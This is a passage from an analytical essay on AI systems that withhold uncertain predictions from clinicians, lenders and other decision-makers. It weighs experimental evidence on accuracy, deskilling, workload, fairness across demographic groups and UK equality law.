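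In the invented 1,000 cases, 60% of the withheld predictions are right. Suppose that hiding the wrong predictions raises accuracy on those cases by 5 points, roughly as it did in the survey. Hiding the right ones would cancel that gain if it lowered accuracy on their cases by just over 3 points. The survey withheld too few right predictions to measure that loss.

The results for different kinds of clinician need even more caution. Jabbour and colleagues call them exploratory and did not test them for significance, because the groups were too small.

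| Group | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used clinical decision support (78 people) | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Had not used it (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% |

The clinicians with AI experience were also older, and more of them were men and physicians, so experience may not be what helped them cope when the predictions disappeared. Being a physician is an unlikely explanation, because physicians as a whole recovered only 2 points. Age or chance might explain the difference. If experience does, hospital staff would get better at coping without AI over time.

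### When the announcement helped

In the Serengeti experiment, a note that the model had deferred raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. This result also contradicted the simulations' assumption, but in a way that favours withholding. Bondi and colleagues also gave the survey to two people who worked professionally with the Serengeti photographs, and both did better when they knew that the model had deferred.

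The deferral message didn't improve the clinicians' decisions, though it might have been expected to if the note helped by making people concentrate. The clinicians rated the same kinds of cases as slightly harder when they saw the message (1.27, compared with 1.17 without AI, on a scale that starts at 1), so recognising that a case is hard isn't enough to improve decisions.

The tasks differ in ways that may matter more. Someone who looks longer at a photograph can find a gazelle on the horizon, but a patient's chart may contain no further clues. The Serengeti participants also answered one question at a time, so they had no other predictions to distract them. They had to choose a point on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal", so they could not err by leaving an answer blank. In the hospital survey, a clinician who forgot about COPD could easily make that mistake by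 leaving its box unticked.

These differences suggest that a hospital should measure unaided accuracy among clinicians who know that the system has withheld a prediction. Accuracy measured before the hospital bought the system could be too high or too low. The table shows the effect on the invented 1,000 cases, keeping the number of correct decisions on the 800 confident cases at 744 throughout.

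| Policy on the 200 uncertain cases | Accuracy on those cases | Correct decisions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the prediction | 68% | 136 | 88.0% |
| Withhold, and the message makes people concentrate | 78.5% | 157 | 90.1% |
| Withhold, and the message changes nothing | 75% | 150 | 89.4% |
| Withhold, and the message harms decisions | 66% | 132 | 87.6% |

The second row adds the 3.5 points that the Serengeti participants gained. The last row lowers 75% roughly in proportion to the fall in the clinicians' accuracy, from 62% to 55%. In that case the hospital would hide 120 correct predictions and end up with four fewer correct decisions in 1,000 than if it always showed the prediction.

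A hospital may not avoid the problem by withholding predictions silently, because clinicians who are used to seeing a score will notice when it is missing. Without a message, they are more likely to assume that the score is low or the screen is broken.

### Self-rated experts and later advice

Withholding a prediction can also affect how people treat the next one they see. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* describes an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 or which credit card to get. Each question had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read a message from the AI and could then change their answer. They never found out which answers were right, which is closer to most clinicians' experience than the instant feedback that Modiste needs.

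One group received advice on all eight questions. The other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions. The researchers chose those two at random, although they had told this group that the AI gave advice only when it would be highly valuable. On the last two questions, everyone received advice to switch to a good option they had not chosen.

The researchers counted as experts the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest. Experts whom the AI had always advised accepted its advice on the last two questions 38.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for experts whom it had sometimes left unadvised. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

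The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. The rise among self-rated experts is less certain on its own, because it falls just short of the usual significance threshold based on the published coefficients, before any adjustments.

Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts listening to advice rather than made them more trusting. When their first answer was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% later. Those who experienced abstention accepted it 60.6% of the time early on and 67.2% later. Noti and Chen's participants also followed advice more closely when they saw it less often.

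The proposed explanation is that checking advice tires people who already have a view. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1, compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale), while other people reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that this reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point rise in acceptance. They also measured effort at the end, so people who had accepted more advice may simply have remembered the task as easier.

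Accepting more advice does not necessarily improve decisions. On the last two questions, about 62% of participants' first answers were already good, and switching from one good option to another gained nothing. Self-rated experts who had experienced abstention finished with 87% good answers, compared with 78% for those who had always received advice, though they had also started with more (71% against 65%). Among other participants, the final figures were 85% for those who had experienced abstention and 90% for those who had not. Across all participants, abstention made almost no difference to final accuracy on these two questions.

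On the middle four questions, people in the abstention group gave good final answers 83% of the time, compared with 91% for people who always had advice. The AI's advice was always sound, so each abstention took away useful help. The AI withheld only half of its advice, which implies that accuracy on the withheld questions was about 75%, hardly above where people had started.

A real system would withhold worse advice than this, so the loss would be smaller and might become a gain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well people decide doubtful cases. But it suggests that withholding some predictions could make confident professionals more willing to use the rest. The calculations with the 1,000 cases leave out this benefit. If the same happened with clinicians, they could become more accurate on the 800 confident cases, where they do worse than the model alone.

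### Feeling expert and being expert

On the first six finance questions, 75% of the self-rated experts' first answers were good, compared with 73% of everyone else's. The self-rated experts' average confidence in those answers was 74 out of 100, compared with 54 for the others. So the self-rated experts weren't especially overconfident, and the others were much less confident despite doing nearly as well. The gap in accuracy was larger on the last two questions, at 68% for the self-rated experts and 60% for the others.

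The researchers also found no sign that people's actual accuracy predicted how they responded to abstention. They conclude that people's beliefs about their own competence matter here, rather than their actual competence. That may be right, but accuracy on two or six questions is a rough measure of financial skill, so a real relationship could easily go undetected.

Asking staff how expert they feel may identify those who will tire of constant advice. To find out who can manage without it, an organisation has to test their unaided decisions. A firm that relied on self-ratings alone might withhold predictions from its most confident staff because they seem to need them least, even though they decide hardly better than anyone else without them.

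The same firm might be reluctant to withhold assistance from staff who doubt themselves. In this experiment, people who doubted themselves gave good first answers nearly three-quarters of the time. Telling such staff that it is normal for the AI to abstain and that their own judgment is usually sound could therefore help them more than another prediction would. Nobody has tested whether such a message works.

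### Whether regular assistance erodes skill

These experiments lasted between 15 and 30 minutes. A hospital would withhold predictions on some patients for years, while its clinicians saw the model's advice on most of the others. Algorithmic resignation relies on those clinicians keeping their skill at deciding unaided, even though they would use it on only some patients.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators who monitor automated industrial plants can lack the skill to take over from the machine. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks that are too hard to automate. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual, but they have had little practice because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of an automated plant still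 have skills from manual control, but their successors may never acquire them. She suggested, among other things, letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift.

Medical researchers have recently tested whether something similar happens with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

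In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those on AI-free days afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

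This study is unusually close to algorithmic resignation, because an outside rule determined when the doctors had to work alone. The main difference is that the rule was based on the date, not the difficulty of the case. The doctors' detection rate fell even though they worked without AI on about half of their patients, which gave them far more unaided practice than a system with 80% coverage would.

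Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, said the result surprised him and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame, according to Fortune (2025). The doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas. That seems more likely than that people with an average of nearly 28 years' experience forgot how to recognise one in three months. Such a habit could form quickly, and might also disappear quickly if the doctors knew about it.

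But the study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it relied on past records and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. Later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

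In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone. A heavier workload is another possible cause. The study includes 795 examinations from before the software arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, with and without AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. If these counts reflect how busy the doctors were, the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they had less time for each patient.

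A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured skill by the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

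| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last, so the doctors apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

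The trial is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't help them while it was on, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors worked in the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and might have been expected to improve in that time through practice alone. AI may have slowed their learning, but nobody can tell without a group of trainees who never used it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

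An editorial about another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, also has an optimistic title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. A serious loss of skill among specialists is possible but unproven. There is less evidence about the trainees Bainbridge worried about, who may learn the job with AI from their first day.

### What a loss of skill would mean for withholding

The Polish figures allow a rough estimate of when partial use of AI stops being worthwhile. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic gains 8.1 points on the share s of examinations with AI and loses 6.0 points on the rest. Its overall rate rises only if

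8.1s − 6.0(1 − s) > 0,

which means that it must use AI in more than about 43% of examinations. At 80% coverage, the clinic would still gain about 5 points overall. The two figures come from different doctors and patients, so this is only an illustration. If the Polish result is right, the 8.1 points may also be too high, because some of the doctors in those trials may have done worse without AI than they would have done before they ever used it.

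If clinicians lost skill, they would probably become less accurate both with and without AI predictions, because they need the same skill to notice a wrong prediction as to decide unaided. The loss would therefore not necessarily make withholding predictions worse than showing them.

Withholding predictions might also protect skill by giving clinicians regular practice. But they would practice only on uncertain cases, which may be a poor way to learn what an ordinary case of COPD looks like. A hospital could follow Bainbridge's suggestion and withhold some confident predictions too. If accuracy on confident cases again falls from 93% to 85% without the prediction, withholding 40 of the 800 confident predictions at random would result in about 3 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 cases. The practice would make up for that loss if it raised accuracy on the 200 uncertain cases by 1.6 percentage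 points.

The hospital would have to tell patients that it withholds AI predictions from clinicians. It could reduce the risk to patients by showing the clinician the prediction once she has committed to an answer. She would then get practice and a second opinion, and the hospital would get a continuous record of how well its staff decide unaided. If their accuracy started to fall, the hospital would find out before it had to rely on them in a power cut.

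### The time that returned cases take

A clinician may take longer to reach a diagnosis without a prediction. Suppose a case takes 4 minutes with a prediction and 10 minutes without one. The 1,000 cases then take 4,000 minutes if the hospital always shows the prediction and 5,200 minutes if it withholds the prediction in 200 cases, which is 30% more time for 14 more correct decisions.

If the hospital doesn't add staff, clinicians who spend 2,000 minutes on the withheld cases have only 2,000 left for the other 800, or 2.5 minutes each. If the rush lowers their accuracy on those cases from 93% to 91%, they make 16 more mistakes, and the policy does more harm than good.

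The experiments show little sign of such a slowdown. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' survey took a median of 20 minutes with the deferral messages and 19 minutes with all the predictions. In the finance experiment, abstention saved time. People took about 52 seconds to choose their first answer to each of the middle four questions, whether or not the AI might abstain. They then spent 23 seconds on the second step if some advice was missing, because they had less to read, and 43 seconds if no advice was ever missing. But none of these participants could order another test or call a colleague, which would take up much of the extra time in a real hospital.

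Letting the model handle easy cases alone can save far more work than the hard ones add. Bondi and colleagues wanted their Serengeti system to sort about 109,000 photographs a month and return only 1% of them to people. They estimate that this would reduce human work from 302 hours to about 3. They got 302 hours by allowing 10 seconds for every photograph, although they estimate that an easy one takes 1 second. With 1 second for each easy photograph, people would need about 33 hours to sort everything. The saving is still large, but the hardest 1% of the photographs would take about 3 of those 33 hours, so a manager who planned staffing by the number of cases would hire too few people.

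A hospital that withholds advice and leaves every decision to its clinicians doesn't reduce their workload in this way, because they still have to decide the easy cases.

Queues are a further problem when the difficult cases go to a separate reviewer. If cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one reviewer can finish μ an hour on average, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as

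W = 1 / (μ − λ).

A reviewer who can finish 12 cases an hour and receives 9 has an average turnaround of 20 minutes. If a more cautious threshold sends her 11 an hour, the average rises to an hour. A 22% increase in cases therefore triples the average turnaround. These figures assume that cases arrive at random and that the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution.

Chow's fixed penalty for abstaining doesn't depend on how many cases are already waiting. Thodoris Lykouris and Wentao Weng account for the queue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). In their model, an algorithm decides whether to keep or remove each new post on a social media platform, whether to send it to a human reviewer, and which post the reviewers should look at next. The algorithm also learns from the reviewers' verdicts, but these arrive late when the queue is long and cover only the posts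 it sent.

Their method balances three losses: the harm from posts that nobody reviews, the harm from delay, and the mistakes the algorithm makes because it learned from unrepresentative posts. They prove that its results come close to the best possible in their model. In practice, the algorithm should therefore be more selective about what it sends to people when they are busy, so the right threshold changes over the day.

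A hospital could copy this by showing more of its doubtful predictions, with a warning, when the emergency department is full. But rushed clinicians are probably the most likely to accept a doubtful prediction without checking it, so the hospital would be relaxing its protection against automation bias when it is most needed. Extra staff at busy times may be better.

A hospital also can't use an average day to plan how many staff it needs for unaided decisions. If 100 patients arrive and the system withholds 20% of its predictions, clinicians have 20 cases to decide unaided. During an outbreak of an unfamiliar illness, 150 patients might arrive and the system might withhold 40% of its predictions, because so many of the patients are unlike those in its training data. Clinicians would then have 60 cases to decide unaided, three times as many, although the number of patients rose by only 50%.

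## Who is harmed or helped when predictions are withheld

In an outbreak, the system withholds predictions for patients who are unlike its training data. In ordinary times, it can also withhold them for groups on whom it has few or poor records. A single threshold then leaves more of these groups' cases to unaided people, which helps or harms the groups depending on how well those people decide.

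### Thin files and noisy scores

Credit records are a well-documented example. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymous American consumers to their mortgages and to a marketing database that showed which consumers had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities. They tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid their mortgages, so the researchers checked whether those applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans.

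The credit score predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who repays, was 7% to 9% lower for them than for other applicants. Using a separate model of lenders' decisions, Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the random error in scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants.

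Much of the problem lies in the records. Some people have "thin files", with only a few loans or a few years of history, and no method of analysis can recover the missing information. When the researchers trained a separate model for each group, or gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, the difference in accuracy barely changed. Differences in the files, such as their length and the variety of accounts, explained about half of the accuracy gap. Thin files tend to stay thin because people who can't get loans can't show that they would repay them.

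Blattner and Nelson calculate that making credit scores as precise for minority applicants as for others would shrink the disparities in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who are worth lending to but whom lenders currently reject.

Noisy records don't always lead to more abstention, however. When a calibrated model has little information about someone, it gives her a probability close to the average, and whether that prediction is withheld depends on the average. Suppose half of all offenders reoffend. With good records, a model might put each offender's risk at 20% or 80%, which has an entropy of 0.72. With poor records, it might put it at 35% or 65%, which has an entropy of 0.93. A system that withholds predictions with an entropy above 0.9 would withhold all the predictions based on poor records and none of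 the others.

Now suppose 10% of loan applicants default. With good records, the model might give 12% of applicants a 50% risk, and the bank would withhold those predictions. With poor records, it might give everyone a 10% risk, which has an entropy of only 0.47. The bank would then withhold no predictions for the group its model has the least information about. It could detect this problem by measuring how much models trained on different samples disagree, as described earlier.

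Sargeant and colleagues expect predictions to be more uncertain for under-represented borrowers. This is plausible, but a bank needs to count its own abstentions to check. In an education study, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict pupils' answers abstained on 20% of cases overall and 19% to 22% for each gender. Abstention was more common for older pupils (22% to 29%) than for younger ones (15% to 18%), probably because older pupils get harder questions.

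A model can also be more uncertain about one group than another when it is about equally accurate for both. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026), a preprint about a model for patient records, reports a 15.3% gap in uncertainty between types of medical facility, with predictions for rural patients being more uncertain. But the model was 85.5% accurate for patients at rural and primary care facilities and 82.6% accurate at large specialist hospitals. Missing data raised the model's uncertainty by 42%, which may partly explain the gap. A single uncertainty threshold would withhold more of the predictions for rural patients, even though these were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

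### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose a hospital's model is uncertain about 10% of the patients in group A and 30% of those in group B. Clinicians who see its predictions make errors on 7% of the cases where the model is confident and 32% of the cases where it is uncertain. If the hospital withholds the uncertain predictions, the error rate on those cases falls to 25%.

| Policy | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Gap |
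|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the prediction | 9.5% | 14.5% | 5.0 points |
| Withhold uncertain predictions | 8.8% | 12.4% | 3.6 points |
| Withhold, but clinicians do worse with group B | 8.8% | 15.4% | 6.6 points |

Withholding helps both groups in the second row, and it helps group B more. In the third row, unaided clinicians still make errors on 25% of group A's uncertain cases, but on 35% of group B's, perhaps because they know less about how the disease appears in group B or because they are prejudiced. Group B would then be better off if the hospital always showed the prediction.

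The change in a group's error rate is

(share of its predictions withheld) × (unaided error − aided error).

For group B, this is 0.3 × (25 − 32) = −2.1 points in the second row and 0.3 × (35 − 32) = +0.9 points in the third. Because the hospital withholds three times as many of group B's predictions, group B gets three times the benefit if clinicians decide equally well for both groups, but it is also harmed more if they decide badly. The hospital can't tell from the threshold alone which of these will happen.

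If the groups are the same size, these are the invented 1,000 cases from earlier sections, and overall accuracy changes from 88.0% to 89.4% in the second row and to 87.9% in the third. A manager who looked only at the overall figure for the third row would conclude that the policy had made almost no difference, although it had helped group A and harmed group B.

A policy can also reduce group B's errors while widening the gap in error rates between the groups. If unaided clinicians err on 31% of group B's uncertain cases, the group's overall error rate falls from 14.5% to 14.2%, but the gap grows from 5.0 to 5.4 percentage points. Someone who mainly wants fewer errors for group B should accept this policy, but someone who mainly wants equality may not.

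Withholding predictions can harm people in ways that error rates don't measure. Sargeant and colleagues point out that loan applicants whose cases go to manual review wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay could go through different processes because the bank has less data on applicants similar to one of them.

### Confident mistakes about some groups

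The example assumes that confident predictions are equally good for both groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, a misleading cue usually appeared with the right answer. Withholding the least confident predictions raised average accuracy on the rest in all five datasets, but it did much less for the group on which the model was already least accurate.

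On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models often predicted a contradiction when a sentence contained words such as "not". When the model answered every question, it was 65% accurate on the worst group and 77% on the next worst. When it abstained on half of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, abstention made the model less accurate on the worst group.

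For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then predict with high confidence that a patient without a tube has no fluid. The patients it misdiagnoses are the ones not yet treated, who need the diagnosis most.

Suppose the model is right about 40 of 100 such patients. It is unsure about 50 of the 100 and gets 25 of those right, but it gets only 15 of the 50 confident predictions right. If the hospital withholds the uncertain predictions, the accuracy of the predictions it shows falls from 40% to 30%. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on how confidence is distributed, abstaining more often raises a group's accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time for that group, and lowers it if the model starts out wrong more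 than half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested only the predictions that the model keeps, not what people would decide in the other cases, so their results don't show that withholding predictions would harm the worst group overall. Most of their groups were also defined by a combination of a right answer and a misleading cue, not by demographics. But the results do show that users can still see a group's worst predictions when a model abstains on uncertain cases. If clinicians made errors on 12% of group B's confident cases instead of 7%, the group's overall error rate would be 3.5 points higher, however the hospital handled the uncertain cases.

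Withholding predictions can also harm some demographic groups. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) predicted whether people in an American dataset had high incomes. When their model abstained on the least certain 20% of cases, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But abstention reduced the false negative rate, the share of high earners the model wrongly labels as low earners, for white men and increased it for the other groups. The gap between black women and white men grew to 40 percentage points. If a bank used such predictions to approve loans, black women with high incomes would be the most likely to be wrongly refused.

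A model can also be confident because its training data are consistently unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that trained a computer program on its past admissions in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's staff apparently had before. If staff had always rejected a certain kind of applicant, a modern model trained on their decisions could recommend rejecting the next one with 99% confidence, and a system that withholds uncertain predictions would still show this one.

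### Who receives the withheld cases

Deferring cases to people can reduce disparities if the system takes account of how those people treat each group. Madras and colleagues designed learning to defer partly for this purpose. If a doctor is biased against some patients, they argue, a less biased model should defer those patients to her less often. To make the combined system fairer, they add a penalty to the training loss for

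½ (|difference in false positive rates| + |difference in false negative rates|),

where each difference is between two groups, such as black and non-black defendants. A designer who gives this penalty more weight will usually have to accept more errors overall.

The researchers tested the method on the records of American defendants and health insurance patients, using simulated decision-makers who had information the model lacked. One was deliberately biased, and the system learned to counteract the bias by deferring at different rates for the two groups. The researchers made another unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about one subgroup, such as younger defendants, and the system deferred fewer of that subgroup's cases. The most accurate versions of the system also did best for the worst-served of four subgroups, so fairness and accuracy did not conflict in this test.

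A lender would find this hard to copy because the system needs many past decisions by the people it defers to, and the right answer for each. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even with good data, the method may be less dependable than a plain threshold on uncertainty. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches on data from eye clinics. The two learned methods generally did worse than those based on uncertainty and were less reliable on unfamiliar data.

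A hospital that only shows or hides advice can do less to protect patients from a biased clinician than a system that decides some cases itself and defers the rest to her, because the clinician makes the final decision whether or not she sees the advice.

People's accuracy can also change with the mix of cases they receive, and that mix can be uneven. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), only 3.2% of the chest X-rays used for training showed a collapsed lung. Three methods set to defer about 10% of all cases to people deferred between 38% and 48% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung.

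They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People were 72% accurate on the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% accurate when 90% were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies followed the same pattern. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, as students do when a multiple-choice test seems to have too many Cs. Participants got no feedback and no warning that the mix might be uneven.

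The participants were amateurs looking at galaxies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. But a bank's loan officers could make a similar mistake. If most of the applicants whose predictions the bank withholds would repay, an officer who has just approved ten in a row may start looking for reasons to refuse the eleventh. The unaided error rate for group B could then rise even if the officer is skilled and unprejudiced. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of cases may be uneven, which would take almost no effort.

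There is little direct evidence about how withholding affects different groups. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) finds that researchers often don't evaluate uncertainty methods systematically across demographic groups. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing benchmarks in medical imaging don't test fairness and deferral together. A hospital would therefore have to do its own measurements of clinicians' errors in each group, with and without AI assistance.

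### Adjusting for each group

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate the model within each group. Suppose it gives 200 loan applicants a 65% chance of repaying, and 130 of them repay: 55 of the 100 in group A and 75 of the 100 in group B. The model is calibrated across all 200, but its estimate is too high for group A and too low for group B. If the bank withholds predictions with an entropy above 0.9, it withholds all 200, because a 65% chance has an entropy of 0.93. After recalibration, it would still withhold group A's predictions (0.99) but show group B's (0.81).

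*RISED* (2026), a proposed set of checks for medical AI, includes this kind of test, with a separate calibration error for each group. *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) describes uncertainty ranges that contain the right answer often enough across the whole population, but not often enough for people in minority groups.

Recalibration needs data on enough people in each group. If the bank had records of only 50 applicants from group B, an observed repayment rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The true rate could easily be 65%, in which case the bank should still withhold the predictions. Recalibration also adds no information to a thin credit file. It corrects a group's average but doesn't help the bank tell good borrowers from bad ones within the group, which Blattner and Nelson found to be the main problem.

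The hospital could also set a separate threshold for each group, so that it withholds 20% of predictions in both groups instead of 10% in group A and 30% in group B. It would then have to hide some confident predictions about group A and show some uncertain ones about group B. Suppose, as before, that clinicians make errors on 15% of confident cases when they can't see the prediction, and on 25% of uncertain cases in both groups.

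| Policy | Withheld from A | Withheld from B | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 10% | 30% | 8.8% | 12.4% |
| Separate thresholds | 20% | 20% | 9.6% | 13.1% |

Equal treatment by this measure would make both groups worse off and narrow the gap between them by only 0.1 points. Separate thresholds make more sense if the hospital sets them by their effect on errors. For example, if clinicians make more errors on group B without predictions than with them, the hospital could show all of group B's predictions and withhold only group A's uncertain ones. Group A's error rate would then be 8.8% and group B's 14.5%. Compared with always showing the prediction, this would help group A and leave group B unchanged.

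Lenders and colleagues try to withhold unfair predictions as well as uncertain ones. Their program looks for groups that the model seems to underrate, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. If the model predicts a low income for a woman in that group, the program compares the ten most similar white men in the data with the ten most similar people from other groups. If the share with high incomes is more than 30 percentage points higher among the white men, the program treats the prediction as possibly unfair and passes it to a person, along with the comparison. The reviewer might find that most of the white men worked longer hours and let the prediction stand.

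This cut the largest gap in false negative rates from 40 percentage points to 20, with the same target of 80% coverage. Accuracy on the remaining predictions was 80%, compared with 83% when the model abstained only because of uncertainty. On reoffending data, the method narrowed the gaps less but didn't reduce accuracy. The researchers haven't tested whether these explanations help reviewers make fairer decisions, which is the method's main purpose.

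As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently served worst. Abstention then made predictions more accurate for the worst-served group in all five of their datasets. Developers have to know which group each training example belongs to, but the finished model doesn't need this information.

All these methods require someone to decide which groups matter. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstaining when confidence is low harms small subgroups most, while existing fair methods usually check only broad ones. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model that was 89% accurate for men with a high body mass index but detected only about 10% of the disease in that group (plus or minus 10 points). A hospital that checked results by sex, but not by sex and body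 mass index together, could miss this.

Adjusting for race can itself do harm. *RISED* cites a 2020 review of at least thirteen widely used clinical algorithms whose race corrections harmed patients. Withholding predictions can also compromise privacy, even with a single threshold. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that patterns of deferral could reveal demographic information about loan applicants. If groups A and B are the same size, and the bank withholds 10% of predictions for A and 30% for B, an applicant with no prediction has a 75% chance of belonging to group B. A loan officer who noticed the pattern could treat a missing prediction as a clue to an applicant's background.

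Better records would prevent most of these harms. A lender could ask applicants with little credit history for other evidence that they pay on time, such as their rent payments. This would take longer than changing a threshold, but it would give both the model and the loan officer new information.

### Equality law in the UK

Sargeant and colleagues ask whether withholding uncertain predictions could be unlawful under the Equality Act 2010. They believe theirs is the first detailed legal analysis of the question in the UK, so they are interpreting untested law. The Act applies to services such as lending and to public functions such as policing. It protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability.

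Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, or because of something so closely tied to one that it amounts to the same thing. Pregnancy is the standard example, because only women can be pregnant. Apart from a few exceptions in the Act, an organisation can't defend direct discrimination by showing it had good reasons.

Sargeant and colleagues think using an uncertainty threshold is probably not direct discrimination. A prediction may be uncertain because of missing data, conflicting evidence or a poorly fitted model, and people of every race and sex receive some uncertain predictions. Other legal scholars have argued that an algorithm can discriminate directly if it relies on close substitutes for a protected characteristic. Sargeant and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that it applies here, because uncertainty is too loosely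 connected to protected characteristics, though they describe the question as open.

Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. It occurs when an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, such as a threshold for withholding predictions, the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation can't justify the rule. Sargeant and colleagues argue that if a lender withholds 30% of predictions for one ethnic group and 10% for another, the first group is at a disadvantage because a larger share of its members face delays and less consistent decisions. On this view, a claimant wouldn't have to show that the lender refused that group more often. Her case would be stronger if the lender could have removed the difference by recalibrating its model.

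The lender could still defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and reducing wrongful refusals would probably count as one. The lender would then have to show that withholding predictions serves this aim and that a less discriminatory method would not achieve it. Sargeant and colleagues name three alternatives: recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and showing the prediction with a warning. The lender might reply that these are too slow or less effective, but it would need evidence.

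Two of these alternatives carry their own legal risks. A bank that sets a different threshold for each ethnic group treats people differently because of their race. Recalibration may do the same if it gives two applicants with identical records different scores because they belong to different groups. Anyone left worse off could claim direct discrimination, and the bank's good intentions would be no defence. Methods that use group membership only during training seem safer, because the finished system applies the same rule to everyone.

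Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings over withholding predictions, because warnings keep everyone in the same decision process. But a warning could itself be unlawful if it led to biased overrides.

The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies to give "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found, without requiring proof of bias, that a police force had breached this duty because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

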